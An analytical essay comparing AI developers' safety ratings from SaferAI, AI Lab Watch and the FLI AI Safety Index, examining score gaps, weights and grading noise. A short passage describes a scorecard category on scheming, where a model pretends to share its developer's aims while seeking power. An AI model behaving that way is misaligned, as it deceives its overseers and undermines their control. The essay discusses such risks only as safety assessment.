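Google DeepMind did change its framework, from version 2.0 to version 3.0. The new version is vaguer but covers more dangers, and it is the only one of the twelve frameworks to include all four areas that SaferAI suggests: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. Version 2.0 set a threshold for AI that could speed up AI research to, for example, twice the rate of 2020–2024, but version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". The new version also mentions an "appropriate governance function" instead of naming three internal councils with a role in safety decisions, as version 2.0 did. SaferAI gave the company 90% for its advisory committees in July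 and lowered that score after the change.

Stelling and colleagues attribute several of Google DeepMind's lower scores to this new wording, but stricter marking probably played a part. Google DeepMind's score for thresholds described in words fell from 90% to 25%, but OpenAI's also fell, by 40 points, even though its wording hadn't changed. Google DeepMind's score for checking that safeguards still work rose from 50% to 75%, even though the paper counts vaguer language against the company on that criterion.

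xAI's small overall drop hides two large changes in opposite directions. Its final framework, published in August 2025, sets out five steps by which someone could use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon. SaferAI considers this the best published example of risk modelling in any framework, and xAI's score for the subject rose from 1% to 31%. But xAI also withdrew or softened promises. The February draft committed the company to having outside experts test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in some cases. The August version says that xAI "may" show outside experts unredacted documents and "may notify" law enforcement. Its score for risk treatment fell to 5%, the lowest of the twelve.

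### Two groups, with Anthropic and OpenAI on top

In December, scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, with a median of 18%. G42, whose framework SaferAI had helped to write, came third with 24%. Microsoft and Amazon scored 18%, NVIDIA 16%, Magic 11% and Naver 10%.

Among the five frontier developers in these ratings, the largest gap between consecutive scores is the 12 points between OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI are one point apart, and Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI are within five points of one another.

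Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI is too small to mean much. Coverage of known risks is among the most heavily weighted criteria, at 5% of the overall score under the 2025 weights. A company that moved from "partially" to "moderately" on that criterion alone would gain 1.25 points overall. The lead also depends on governance counting for a quarter of the overall score. Anthropic is 14 points ahead of OpenAI on governance and three ahead on risk treatment, but six behind on risk identification and seven behind on risk analysis. Without governance, OpenAI would lead by about three points.

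Even within governance, the result depends on what SaferAI rewards. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), which reproduces SaferAI's mid-2025 scores for this dimension, shows OpenAI with 90% and Anthropic with 25% for a board committee that oversees risk decisions. Anthropic scores 75% for oversight by a body outside the board, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and OpenAI scores 0%. The two criteria have equal weight, so Anthropic comes out slightly ahead on oversight. A rater who gave more weight to a board committee that can reverse decisions than to a trust that receives reports could easily put OpenAI first.

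Other parts of Anthropic's governance score are harder to dispute. Anthropic is the only one of the twelve developers with a dedicated executive in charge of its safety policy. It also promises staff an anonymous way to report breaches, protection from retaliation, and no contracts that would stop them from raising safety concerns in public. SaferAI gave Anthropic 90% for this and OpenAI 25%.

The gap between the top two companies and the rest is much larger than the changes in OpenAI's total from rescoring. The gap comes mainly from risk treatment and governance. Anthropic specifies how often it will retest its models, both by time and by growth in computing power, and was the only company to score 100% for doing so. Both Anthropic and OpenAI describe some of their security measures in detail. xAI, which says only that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards", scored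 zero for security measures, and Meta scored 10%.

On risk analysis, by contrast, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all score 21%. SaferAI found little difference between them in how clearly they define when a model becomes too dangerous.

### A company that copied every best practice

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 51% if it combined the best passage on each criterion from all twelve frameworks. Anthropic, the highest scorer, would therefore gain 17 points by adopting commitments that other companies have already published. That is about the same as its 18-point lead over xAI, the lowest scorer of the five frontier developers.

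The composite scores 75% on governance, 54% on risk treatment, 47% on risk identification and 28% on risk analysis. The researchers suggest that companies can borrow governance practices, such as internal audit, from older industries, but that good ways to set and measure limits on AI risk may not exist yet.

The 51% composite score is probably slightly too low. The composite gets 28% on risk analysis, the same as OpenAI's framework alone. But Meta's framework scores higher than OpenAI's for stating how much risk the company will accept, and G42's scores 80 points higher for its security requirements, so a composite of the best passages should score above 28% on risk analysis.

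Even a corrected composite would fall well short of full marks, partly because of the choice of standard. Stelling and colleagues call the standard aspirational, since nuclear power and aviation have had decades to develop their methods. A score of 34% means that a company's framework contains roughly a third of what SaferAI hopes to see, weighted by how important SaferAI thinks each item is. It doesn't mean that the company removes a third of the risk.

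### The 2026 frameworks

According to the Future of Life Institute, three of the five frontier developers had replaced or supplemented the documents behind their December scores by the time of SaferAI's July 2026 update. Anthropic had moved from version 2.2 of its policy to the third version, Google DeepMind had moved to version 3.1 of its framework, and Meta had published a longer framework that adds loss of control as a category of catastrophic risk. OpenAI and xAI still used their 2025 documents. The December scores for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are therefore based on commitments that have since been superseded.

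Anthropic's changes could raise or lower its score. The third version dropped the company's commitment to pause unilaterally, which is relevant to a criterion worth just over 3% of the total. Anthropic had 50% on that criterion in December. Falling to zero would lower its total by 1.6 points, enough to put Anthropic behind OpenAI.

Other changes could raise the score. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports. Its separate compliance document also defines large-scale harm as more than 50 deaths from a single incident or $1 billion in damage, the kind of figure its main policy had lacked. SaferAI left this document out of the December ratings because it considered the main policy more comprehensive.

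### Grading the document instead of the company

The main objection to SaferAI's ratings is that they are based on a company's written framework, which may not match its behavior. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may underrate a company with strong practices and little documentation, and overrate one with detailed commitments that it doesn't keep.

Google DeepMind may be an example of the first. In the mid-2025 scores the Future of Life Institute reproduced, SaferAI gave it 0% for describing its security measures precisely. If Stein-Perlman's impression of strong security at Google is correct, the company lost marks for measures it had in place but not described in its framework.

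xAI shows a different problem. Its draft framework contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and the final framework in August left them out. A reader who saw only the August document would see a vague policy, and would miss that the company had dropped a limit after one of its models had passed it.

SaferAI's criteria reward a company for having a process but don't measure how good the process is. A company could set its danger thresholds too high to catch anything, or hire auditors who lack expertise or independence, and still score well.

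SaferAI responds that it chose practices that companies ought to document in public. On this view, a low score means that the framework, "taken at face value, likely describes inadequate risk management". Without independent audits, outsiders can't tell a careful company with a thin framework from a careless one, and regulators have little use for a promise that nobody can check. Frameworks are also acquiring legal force. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The European Union's code of practice for AI companies requires signatories to submit their frameworks to regulators.

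This is a good defence of the ratings as a measure of accountability, but a weaker one for using them to judge which company is more careful. A company that expects to be fined for breaking its promises has a reason to make fewer and vaguer ones. If it did, its score would fall even though its conduct stayed the same.

On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest score belongs to a smaller company outside the five frontier developers. Stelling and colleagues suggest either that the frontier developers could learn from these companies, or that companies with less advanced models find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. If the second explanation is right, some of the highest scores went to promises that were easy to make.

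### Companies without a framework

SaferAI does not score companies without a framework, so its December ratings omit Zhipu (Z.ai) and DeepSeek. Its first ratings drew on a wider range of documents, so xAI could receive a zero before it had published a framework.

The median of 18% excludes these companies, which have not published a framework. On SaferAI's scale, 0% means that a framework doesn't mention a subject at all, so a company with no framework would arguably score zero throughout, 34 points behind Anthropic, and including it would widen the spread. The AI Safety Index takes roughly this approach. Its 2025 grading scale for safety frameworks assigned an F where none existed, and Zhipu and DeepSeek both received an F.

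A score of zero would imply more knowledge about the two companies than anyone has. According to the Future of Life Institute, both have signed a set of safety commitments from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under a Chinese ministry. Signatories promise, among other things, to strengthen their assessment of how people could abuse AI in frontier fields. SaferAI would probably give little credit for such general pledges. Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba all signed the same text, so it gives no basis for ranking one above another.

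## How large were the gaps in AI Lab Watch?

In July 2025, Anthropic had the highest score on AI Lab Watch, at 27%, followed by Google DeepMind at 21%, OpenAI at 17%, Meta at 5%, xAI and Microsoft at 3% each, and DeepSeek at 1%. Unlike SaferAI, AI Lab Watch could rate DeepSeek because its creator, Zach Stein-Perlman, scored companies on anything they had made public. He stopped updating the site in September 2025, so these scores describe the companies as they were in 2025.

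### What the scorecard counted

Stein-Perlman listed actions that he thought would make an AI catastrophe less likely, then looked for public evidence that each company was taking them. He published a first version in 2024 and rewrote the content from scratch for the 2025 version. A company's score may therefore have changed between the two even if its behaviour did not.

The 2025 scorecard had seven categories:

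- Risk assessment covers dangerous-capability evaluations, human uplift trials, and preparation for checking whether a model will behave well when the stakes are high.
- Scheming prevention covers readiness for a model that pretends to share its developer's aims while working to gain power, especially when the company is using the model internally.
- Boosting safety research covers publishing work on extreme risks and helping outside researchers, for instance by mentoring them or giving them deep access to models.
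- Misuse prevention covers safeguards against catastrophic misuse by customers who connect their own software to a model.
- Extreme security covers preparation to protect a model from theft by the most capable state hackers.
- Risk information sharing covers openness about incidents, risks and capabilities.
- Planning covers the possibility that dangerous capabilities arrive soon and that making them safe turns out to be hard.

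Stein-Perlman weighted each category by how important it was for safety at the time and by how much his criteria could reveal about it. A low weight could therefore mean that the category mattered less or that outsiders had no good way to measure it.

The next table gives the scores for 13 July 2025, in percent. The figure after an arrow is the score on the site when Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining it. The rows for information sharing, planning and the overall score give only July figures.

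| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27 | 44 | 29 | 32 → 34 | 1 → 6 | 1 → 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Scheming prevention | 21 | 3 → 4 | 8 | 2 → 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Boosting safety research | 14 | 68 → 70 | 56 → 52 | 37 → 35 | 28 → 25 | 0 | 15 → 13 | 8 |
| Misuse prevention | 12 | 12 → 14 | 4 | 5 → 9 | 0 | 0 → 1 | 0 | 0 |
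| Extreme security | 12 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Risk information sharing | 8 | 35 | 13 | 32 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Planning | 6 | 14 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Overall (July) | 100 | 27 | 21 | 17 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

If the weights and the last two categories stayed at their July values, the final totals would be about 28% for Anthropic, 20% for Google DeepMind, 18% for OpenAI, 6% for Meta and 4% for xAI. The totals for Microsoft and DeepSeek would be roughly unchanged. Google DeepMind's lead over OpenAI would have shrunk from 3.6 points to 2.1 in about two months, while Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind would have grown from 6.4 to 7.7.

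### Where the order changes

The overall ranking had a clear break in the middle, where OpenAI, in third place, was 12 points ahead of Meta. That gap was larger than the 10 points between Anthropic and OpenAI.

The order of the top three companies varied by category. Anthropic led on risk assessment, safety research, misuse prevention and information sharing. Google DeepMind led on scheming prevention, extreme security and planning, which together made up 39% of the total weight. On planning, Google DeepMind scored 26% and Anthropic 14%, while no other company scored above 1%. OpenAI scored lower than Google DeepMind overall but higher on risk assessment, misuse prevention and information sharing.

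xAI's score for information sharing is the strangest in the table. At 28%, it was close to OpenAI's 32% and more than double Google DeepMind's 13%, although xAI scored 2% or less on everything else. This one category supplied about three quarters of xAI's overall score. One possible explanation is that the category also rewarded companies for not publishing some of the research that makes models more capable. A company that publishes little research would find that easy. Meta and DeepSeek, which have both released powerful models for anyone to download, scored zero.

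Risk assessment and safety research supplied between 75% and 79% of the July total for each of the three leaders. Safety research accounted for 4.3 points of the 10.1-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. Other developers can benefit from the research Anthropic publishes, but a company can publish excellent research and still be careless with its own models.

### Large ratios, small differences

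When scores are low, a lead can be large as a ratio but small in points. In July, Google DeepMind scored 8% on scheming prevention, more than two and a half times Anthropic's 3%. But the difference was five points out of 100, and because the category had a weight of 21%, it added only about one point to Google DeepMind's overall score. On risk assessment, Anthropic's 44% was only about one and a half times Google DeepMind's 29%, but that lead was worth about four points overall.

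The ratio is also sensitive to small changes in the scores. When Anthropic's score for scheming prevention rose from 3% to 4%, the ratio of Google DeepMind's score to Anthropic's fell from 2.7 to 2. A one-point change would hardly have altered the ratio for risk assessment.

The same pattern appears when we combine the three categories most directly concerned with stopping a dangerous model from doing damage: scheming prevention, misuse prevention and extreme security. Together they were worth 45 of the 100 available points. In July, Google DeepMind earned 2.8 of those points, Anthropic 2.4, OpenAI 1.0 and DeepSeek 0.4. Google DeepMind therefore had more than six times DeepSeek's score, but both had done very little of what Stein-Perlman was asking for. By the time the site closed, Anthropic led Google DeepMind in this group by about a tenth of a point.

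For the argument against one company pausing alone, the differences in points matter more than the ratios between scores, and in these three categories the most careful company was only slightly better prepared than the least careful one. But some of the low scores may reflect timing. Stein-Perlman wanted safeguards against misuse in place once models could cause catastrophic harm, and extreme security by the time AI was massively speeding up research, so a company that scored 3% on security in 2025 was not necessarily late.

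### Do the percentages mean anything?

Stein-Perlman himself had little confidence in the percentages. He wrote on the site that he endorsed "the words more than the numbers" and that the scores and weights were largely judgment calls. Readers could click on any score to see the evidence behind it.

In the discussion of the 2025 launch, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, asked why there were so many numbers if the author didn't feel great about them. Stein-Perlman replied that they were much better than any existing substitute, and that he knew of no good way to make them less prominent while preserving their value. He later added that they contained "a lot of real info" that a more conservative design would lose. Oliver Habryka, who had worked on the site's design, thought the numbers helped readers find the interesting parts, usually where companies differed most or scores were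 especially high or low.

Another reader, Anders Lindström, liked the breakdown of each company's position but called it "silly to give a score based on guesswork". When others disagreed, he asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean, and nobody in the thread answered him.

A score is roughly the share of the listed actions for which a company earned credit, weighted by Stein-Perlman's view of how important each action is and how much it reveals. Like SaferAI's percentages, it doesn't measure the share of risk removed. Anthropic scored 27% and OpenAI 17%, but this doesn't mean Anthropic was 1.6 times as careful, because a different list of actions would have produced a different ratio. Lindström was right about that, but the scores were still useful for showing which companies had done almost nothing in a category, which is enough to support Habryka's defence of them.

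The choice of weights had relatively little influence on the ranking. If all seven categories had counted equally, Anthropic would have scored 26%, Google DeepMind 20% and OpenAI 15% in July, with Meta and xAI tied at 4%. The scores within each category are harder to check because they came from one person's judgement, and there are no other scorers' ratings to compare them with.

### The companion site on safety claims

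Risk assessment had the largest weight and supplied most of Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind, so it matters how informative the companies' tests were. Around the time he relaunched the scorecard, Stein-Perlman opened a second site, AI Safety Claims Analysis, which examined whether test results supported the conclusions companies drew from them. He called it mostly a reference work for AI safety professionals, according to Reletter's *AI Lab Watch* page, a directory entry for his newsletter.

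His announcement, *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, criticised five of the seven companies in the scorecard, all but Microsoft and DeepSeek. He said openly that he had cherry-picked bad examples, so they can't support a ranking, but they show what lay behind the scores:

- OpenAI concluded that its o3 model could not yet give novices meaningful help in creating biological threats. But o3 matched or beat human experts on three of the four biology tests it reported, and OpenAI said the other was close to being too easy to be useful. OpenAI didn't explain what result would have changed its conclusion.
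- Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 24% on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and that the previous version of the model scored 21%. METR had already got 51% from that previous version. Anthropic said differences in infrastructure made its scores not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman suspected that Anthropic had not done enough to draw out the model's full ability, which would make its results "pretty meaningless".
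- Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved four of the twelve hardest challenges in a new cyber test, apparently enough to set off the company's early warning. Stein-Perlman thought the test itself was good, but the company didn't say what score would count as dangerous or how people performed on it.
- Meta found that its models did badly on a set of cyber tests and concluded that such models were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence. Other researchers let the model reason step by step and use tools, and its score on one test rose from 5% to 100%. Meta acknowledged the limitation in its next set of tests but used the same method again.
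- xAI had not yet run any tests for dangerous capabilities.

These examples are evidence of a gap between the companies that reported serious tests and xAI, which had none. They are weaker evidence for the 15-point gap between Anthropic and Google DeepMind on risk assessment, because weaknesses in how both companies ran or reported their tests made it hard to tell what their models could do. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) similarly argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually failed to explain why their results, which often looked strong, indicated safety, especially for biological and cyber threats.

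By August 2025, as Stein-Perlman wrote in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biology capabilities, meaning that the models could substantially help extremists, though not states, create biological weapons. The case for safety then depended on blocking dangerous answers and preventing theft of the model, and no longer on showing that the model was too weak to help.

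That made the scorecard's misuse category more important, and the highest score there was Anthropic's, at just 14%. The scores for extreme security are less relevant to these claims, because the companies were promising to keep their models away from extremists, while Stein-Perlman was asking for protection against the best state hackers.

### The end of the scorecard

Stein-Perlman's last newsletter issue, *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), covered lobbying, which the scorecard had no category for. Adding a lobbying category would probably have widened Anthropic's lead. Anthropic supported California's SB 53 and opposed federal attempts to override state AI laws. OpenAI opposed the bill, and both OpenAI and Meta supported overriding state laws. Stein-Perlman still counted Anthropic among the companies that opposed strong regulation, because it generally resisted rules that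 went beyond transparency.

That same month, he announced on the site that he was no longer maintaining it and might return to it or hand it over. He gave no reason. His profile in 2026 describes his work as research into priorities for philanthropists concerned with the long-term future.

He had discussed the project's limits from the start. In the 2024 discussion under *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, a reader asked whether he wanted to take it much further, and he mentioned that improving it would mean giving up other work. He thought a scorecard meant to attract attention would need criteria that more people could agree on, a credible organisation behind it, and recognised experts to do the scoring. He expected someone else to produce one soon, and the Future of Life Institute published its first AI Safety Index seven months later.

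## Have the gaps lasted from one edition of the AI Safety Index to the next?

Anthropic has finished first in all four editions of the AI Safety Index, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind always in the next two places. Below them, the order has changed with every edition. Meta and Zhipu (Z.ai), for instance, have swapped places each time. The gap between the top three and the rest has grown, but Anthropic's lead over OpenAI has shrunk to less than half its original size.

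### Overall scores since 2024

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) graded six companies. The institute added DeepSeek in Summer 2025, Alibaba Cloud in Winter 2025 and Mistral in Summer 2026.

| Company | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
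| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Zhipu | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |

The next table shows three gaps across the four editions. Its last row gives the average amount a company's score moved, up or down, since the previous edition.

| | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
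|---|---|---|---|---|
| First to second place | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Anthropic to OpenAI | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Third to fourth place | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Average change per company | – | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI fell from 0.81 to 0.36 points in a year and has hardly changed since. OpenAI's score has risen by 0.96 points since December 2024 and Anthropic's by 0.53, with nearly all of Anthropic's gain coming by Summer 2025.

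The first two rows differ in December 2024 because Google DeepMind was then in second place, 0.23 points ahead of OpenAI. By Summer 2025 it was 0.34 points behind. OpenAI now leads by 0.27 points, only slightly more than the lead Google DeepMind lost in seven months.

The gap between third and fourth place was small at first. In December 2024, OpenAI was only 0.21 points ahead of Zhipu, too little to separate the top three clearly from the rest. That gap also depends on which company is fourth, which has been Zhipu once, xAI twice and Meta once. A steadier measure uses only the six companies included in every edition and compares the average score of the three leaders with the average of Meta, Zhipu and xAI. On that measure, the gap was 0.83 points in December 2024, then 1.20, 1.22 and 1.37 in the next three editions.

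Scores have changed by an average of 0.2 to 0.5 points from one edition to the next, which gives a rough idea of how large a gap needs to be to last. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind both fall within that range, while Google DeepMind's lead of 0.69 over Meta is well above it. The average change includes both noise in the grading and real changes in what companies did, so it isn't a margin of error. It also includes shifts that affect all companies, which don't change the gaps. Scores rose on average in both 2025 editions, by 0.32 and then 0.24, and fell by 0.16 in Summer 2026.

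Between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, the top three companies' scores changed by an average of 0.04 points, compared with 0.33 for the other five.

### Small moves across letter boundaries

Letter grades exaggerate some of these changes and hide others. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C in Summer 2026 because its score slipped from 2.31 to 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. One reviewer lowering OpenAI's grade by a full letter in a single domain could have caused the entire drop.

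The Future of Life Institute marked OpenAI's fall with a downward arrow in its results table. Google DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much as OpenAI's, and Alibaba Cloud's by nearly four times as much, but both companies kept their letter grades and neither got an arrow.

The same thing happened to OpenAI within a domain a year earlier. In Summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave it an F for existential safety, with a score of 0.67, 0.03 short of a D-. Google DeepMind scored 0.77 and got a D-. OpenAI's score did fall, from 0.93, and reviewers were worried that the company had lost most of its researchers in the area. But a reader who saw only the letters would have thought Google DeepMind was much better prepared than OpenAI, when their scores were a tenth of a point apart.

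The institute published numerical domain scores in the first three editions, and these confirm that it rounds down when assigning letter grades. In Winter 2025, for example, Google DeepMind scored 2.68 for risk assessment and received a C+, although it was 0.02 short of a B-.

### Companies that rose and fell

In Winter 2025, the five companies below the top three were within 0.19 points of one another. Half a year later, the same five were spread over 0.85 points. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI lost 0.52 points and dropped from fourth to seventh.

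DeepSeek's score changed most, rising from 0.37 to 1.02 in the second half of 2025 and then falling to 0.47. The rise came mainly from information sharing (0 to 1.74) and risk assessment (0 to 1.00). The Future of Life Institute reported some progress at the company, saying that its employees had become more outspoken about frontier risks and that it had contributed to safety standards. The institute had also started briefing its reviewers on Chinese regulation, which may have made them more generous, but it kept the briefings in 2026, when DeepSeek's score fell.

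DeepSeek's testing probably didn't improve this much and then get worse. Reviewers looked at the same flagship model, R1, in both 2025 editions. The institute gave DeepSeek 1.00 for risk assessment but still advised it to set up a risk assessment process, including "basic model evaluations".

Scores for companies without a safety framework help check whether grading was consistent between editions, because reviewers had no document to reread and judge differently. In December 2024, Meta, xAI and Zhipu had no framework and each scored 0.35 in that domain. In Summer 2025, Zhipu and DeepSeek had none and each scored 0. In Winter 2025, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had none and each scored 0.55. The score for having no framework rose by more than half a point in half a year, although reviewers may have credited other things, such as signing a general safety pledge.

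These swings matter for the argument against pausing when the supposed rival is one of these companies. In Summer 2025, xAI scored 0.61 points higher than Zhipu, but a year later it scored 0.23 points lower. Someone who used the Summer 2025 scores to argue that xAI was the more careful of the two would have had to reverse that conclusion a year later.

### What the institute changed

Some of the movement in the scores comes from the index itself, because the institute has revised it for every edition.

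| Edition | Indicators | Reviewers | Companies that answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 42 | 7 | xAI, Zhipu |
| Summer 2025 | 33 | 6 | OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu |
| Winter 2025 | 35 | 8 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Zhipu |
| Summer 2026 | 37 | 7 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Zhipu |

The largest revision came after the first edition, when the institute dropped indicators on carbon offsets, terms of service and military work, among others. It brought military work back in Summer 2026 but moved it from the governance domain to current harms.

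The Winter 2025 edition dropped two one-off tests of how well models resist attack, because the institute had no way to repeat them on newer models, and replaced them with benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety. It also added three indicators for supporting voluntary commitments. One covers support for the institute's own statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable.

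Removing the two tests may have lowered OpenAI's score for current harms. That score rose from 1.68 to 3.00 in Summer 2025, the highest of any company, and reviewers praised OpenAI and Anthropic for improving their models' resistance to attack. In Winter 2025, without the two tests, the score fell to 1.77. But OpenAI's conduct probably mattered too, since the winter report urged the company to do more to prevent suicides and to act "less adversarially toward alleged victims".

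Lobbying on AI safety laws has moved twice. The institute counted it under transparency in December 2024, under governance in Summer 2025, and under information sharing since Winter 2025. This helps explain some large changes in Anthropic's domain scores. (For Summer 2026, the institute published only letters for the domains.)

| Anthropic's score | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
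|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 2.67 | 2.50 | 3.18 | C+ |
| Current harms | 2.83 | 2.80 | 2.43 | B- |
| Safety frameworks | 1.67 | 2.15 | 2.65 | B- |
| Existential safety | 1.57 | 1.00 | 1.22 | D+ |
| Governance | 2.42 | 3.70 | 2.82 | B |
| Information sharing | 1.63 | 3.70 | 3.74 | B+ |

In Summer 2025, reviewers weighted lobbying heavily in the governance domain, and Anthropic did well on it. When the institute moved lobbying to the information sharing domain, Anthropic's governance score fell by 0.88 points, and its information sharing score was already so high that the extra indicator could add little. OpenAI's governance score, which reviewers had marked down for lobbying, rose from 1.70 to 2.54.

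As a result, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in governance shrank from 2.00 points to 0.28. If that lead had stayed the same, Anthropic's overall lead would have grown to about 0.65 in Winter 2025 instead of falling to 0.36. At least some of the narrowing probably came from moving an indicator from one heading to another. OpenAI also narrowed the gap by completing a restructuring that one reviewer thought was "far better than expected".

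Anthropic's overall score rose by only 0.03 between the two 2025 editions, but its six domain scores moved by an average of 0.45, with rises in some domains largely offsetting falls in others. The small change in the overall score is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that Anthropic's practices stayed the same.

Reviewers also seem to have become more generous about risk assessment in Winter 2025. All seven companies that appeared in both 2025 editions scored higher, by an average of 0.84 points, although the six indicators were the same. Some had improved, such as xAI and Zhipu, which had disclosed more about their testing. But Anthropic's score rose by 0.68 even though it had not repeated the human uplift trial that reviewers had praised in the previous edition. By Summer 2026, its grade was back down to a C+.

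A score can also stay stable despite an important change. After Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause alone, its score for safety frameworks rose slightly, from 2.65 to at least the 2.7 needed for a B-, and its overall score fell by 0.01. Reviewers may have thought that other parts of the new policy made up for the loss. But a company's willingness to stop matters a great deal to the argument against pausing, and the overall score barely reflected the change.

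The panel has changed less than the indicators. Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Sneha Revanur have served on it for all four editions, while Yoshua Bengio left after the first. Six of the seven reviewers in Summer 2026 had also graded the previous edition, and the seventh, Robert Trager, was new. But not every reviewer grades every domain, so the group grading a particular domain could have changed more than the panel as a whole.

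### The company survey

Companies choose whether to answer the company survey, but in December 2024 the institute penalised those that refused.

Only xAI and Zhipu answered that first survey, which had 85 questions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta pointed the Future of Life Institute to material they had already published, and OpenAI declined to take part. The institute described the penalty inconsistently, as one grade step (about 0.3 points) in its account of the method but as a full grade point in its instructions to reviewers. The penalty applied to only one of the six domains, so it would have lowered a company's overall score by either 0.05 or 0.17 points.

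The penalty did not change the gaps among the three leaders if, as seems likely, the institute applied it to all of them. But it made Zhipu look closer to them. Without a full-point deduction, OpenAI's lead over Zhipu would have been 0.38 instead of 0.21. The penalty may also explain why xAI and Zhipu outscored Anthropic on transparency. Anthropic scored 1.63 there, and a full point more would have put it first.

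The institute also planned a small bonus for xAI and Zhipu, as smaller companies with less capable models, but dropped it. It says that dropping the bonus did not affect the ranking. That is true if the bonus was a third of a grade step, as in the grading sheet. In the description of the method, however, the bonus is given as a third of a point, which would have lifted Zhipu to 1.44 overall, ahead of OpenAI.

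The institute describes no such penalty in later editions. It cut the survey to 34 questions in 2025 and now treats participation as one of ten indicators under information sharing, so taking part has little direct effect on a company's grade. But a company's answers can also help its grades in other domains, where they serve as evidence.

Google DeepMind responded to the institute's survey for the first time in Winter 2025. It had no public whistleblowing policy, but it described its internal arrangements in its response. The institute says these details earned it the highest assessment of governance quality. The company's score for the governance domain rose from 1.00 to 1.80.

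Five companies have either answered the survey for the first time or stopped answering it since December 2024. The next table compares the change in their overall scores with the average change for companies whose participation stayed the same.

| Company | Edition | Participation | Change in score | Average change for companies with no switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Summer 2025 | First answer | +0.78 | +0.22 |
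| Google DeepMind | Winter 2025 | First answer | +0.32 | +0.27 |
| Anthropic | Winter 2025 | First answer | +0.03 | +0.27 |
| Meta | Summer 2026 | First answer | +0.22 | -0.17 |
| xAI | Summer 2026 | First refusal | -0.52 | -0.17 |

In four of the five cases, the company that answered did better than the others, or the one that refused did worse. The average advantage from answering is about 0.2 points, but this is very weak evidence because there are only five cases and each had other possible causes.

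Anthropic is the clearest counterexample, scoring 2.64 without answering the survey and 2.67 after answering it. In Summer 2025, the edition it didn't answer, it still got 3.70 for information sharing. A company that already publishes a lot may have little to gain from answering. DeepSeek has never answered, so answering the survey can't be why its score rose by 0.65 points and then fell by 0.55.

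Other likely causes of Meta's rise include a fuller framework, more thorough testing and a change in its attitude to risk that reviewers noticed after a leadership reshuffle.

xAI's first refusal came in the same edition as the scandal over its chatbot's sexualised images. But the scandal counted mainly towards its current harms score, which was already down to 0.57. Even a fall to zero there would explain less than a fifth of xAI's overall loss.

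Information sharing and governance account for more of the loss, over 40% together. xAI's score for information sharing fell from 2.20 to below 1.3, and its score for governance fell from 1.20 to below 0.7. The survey provides some of the best evidence in these two domains. In Winter 2025, for example, xAI used it to describe who handled whistleblowing complaints and how the company protected the people who made them.

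xAI's refusal to answer probably contributed to its fall, but reviewers also criticised its silence on most policy questions and saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

### How much of a gap could be noise?

With individual grades confidential, an estimate of the error needs assumptions. Suppose five reviewers grade each domain and their grades for a given company typically differ from the average by a full letter, or one point. Statisticians would call this a standard deviation of one. If each reviewer's errors are independent, the calculation goes as follows:

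1. Averaging five grades reduces the error in a domain score to 1/√5, or about 0.45 points.
2. Averaging six domains reduces the error in the overall score to 0.45/√6, or about 0.18.
3. A gap includes the errors in two companies' scores, so its error is 0.18 × √2, or about 0.26.

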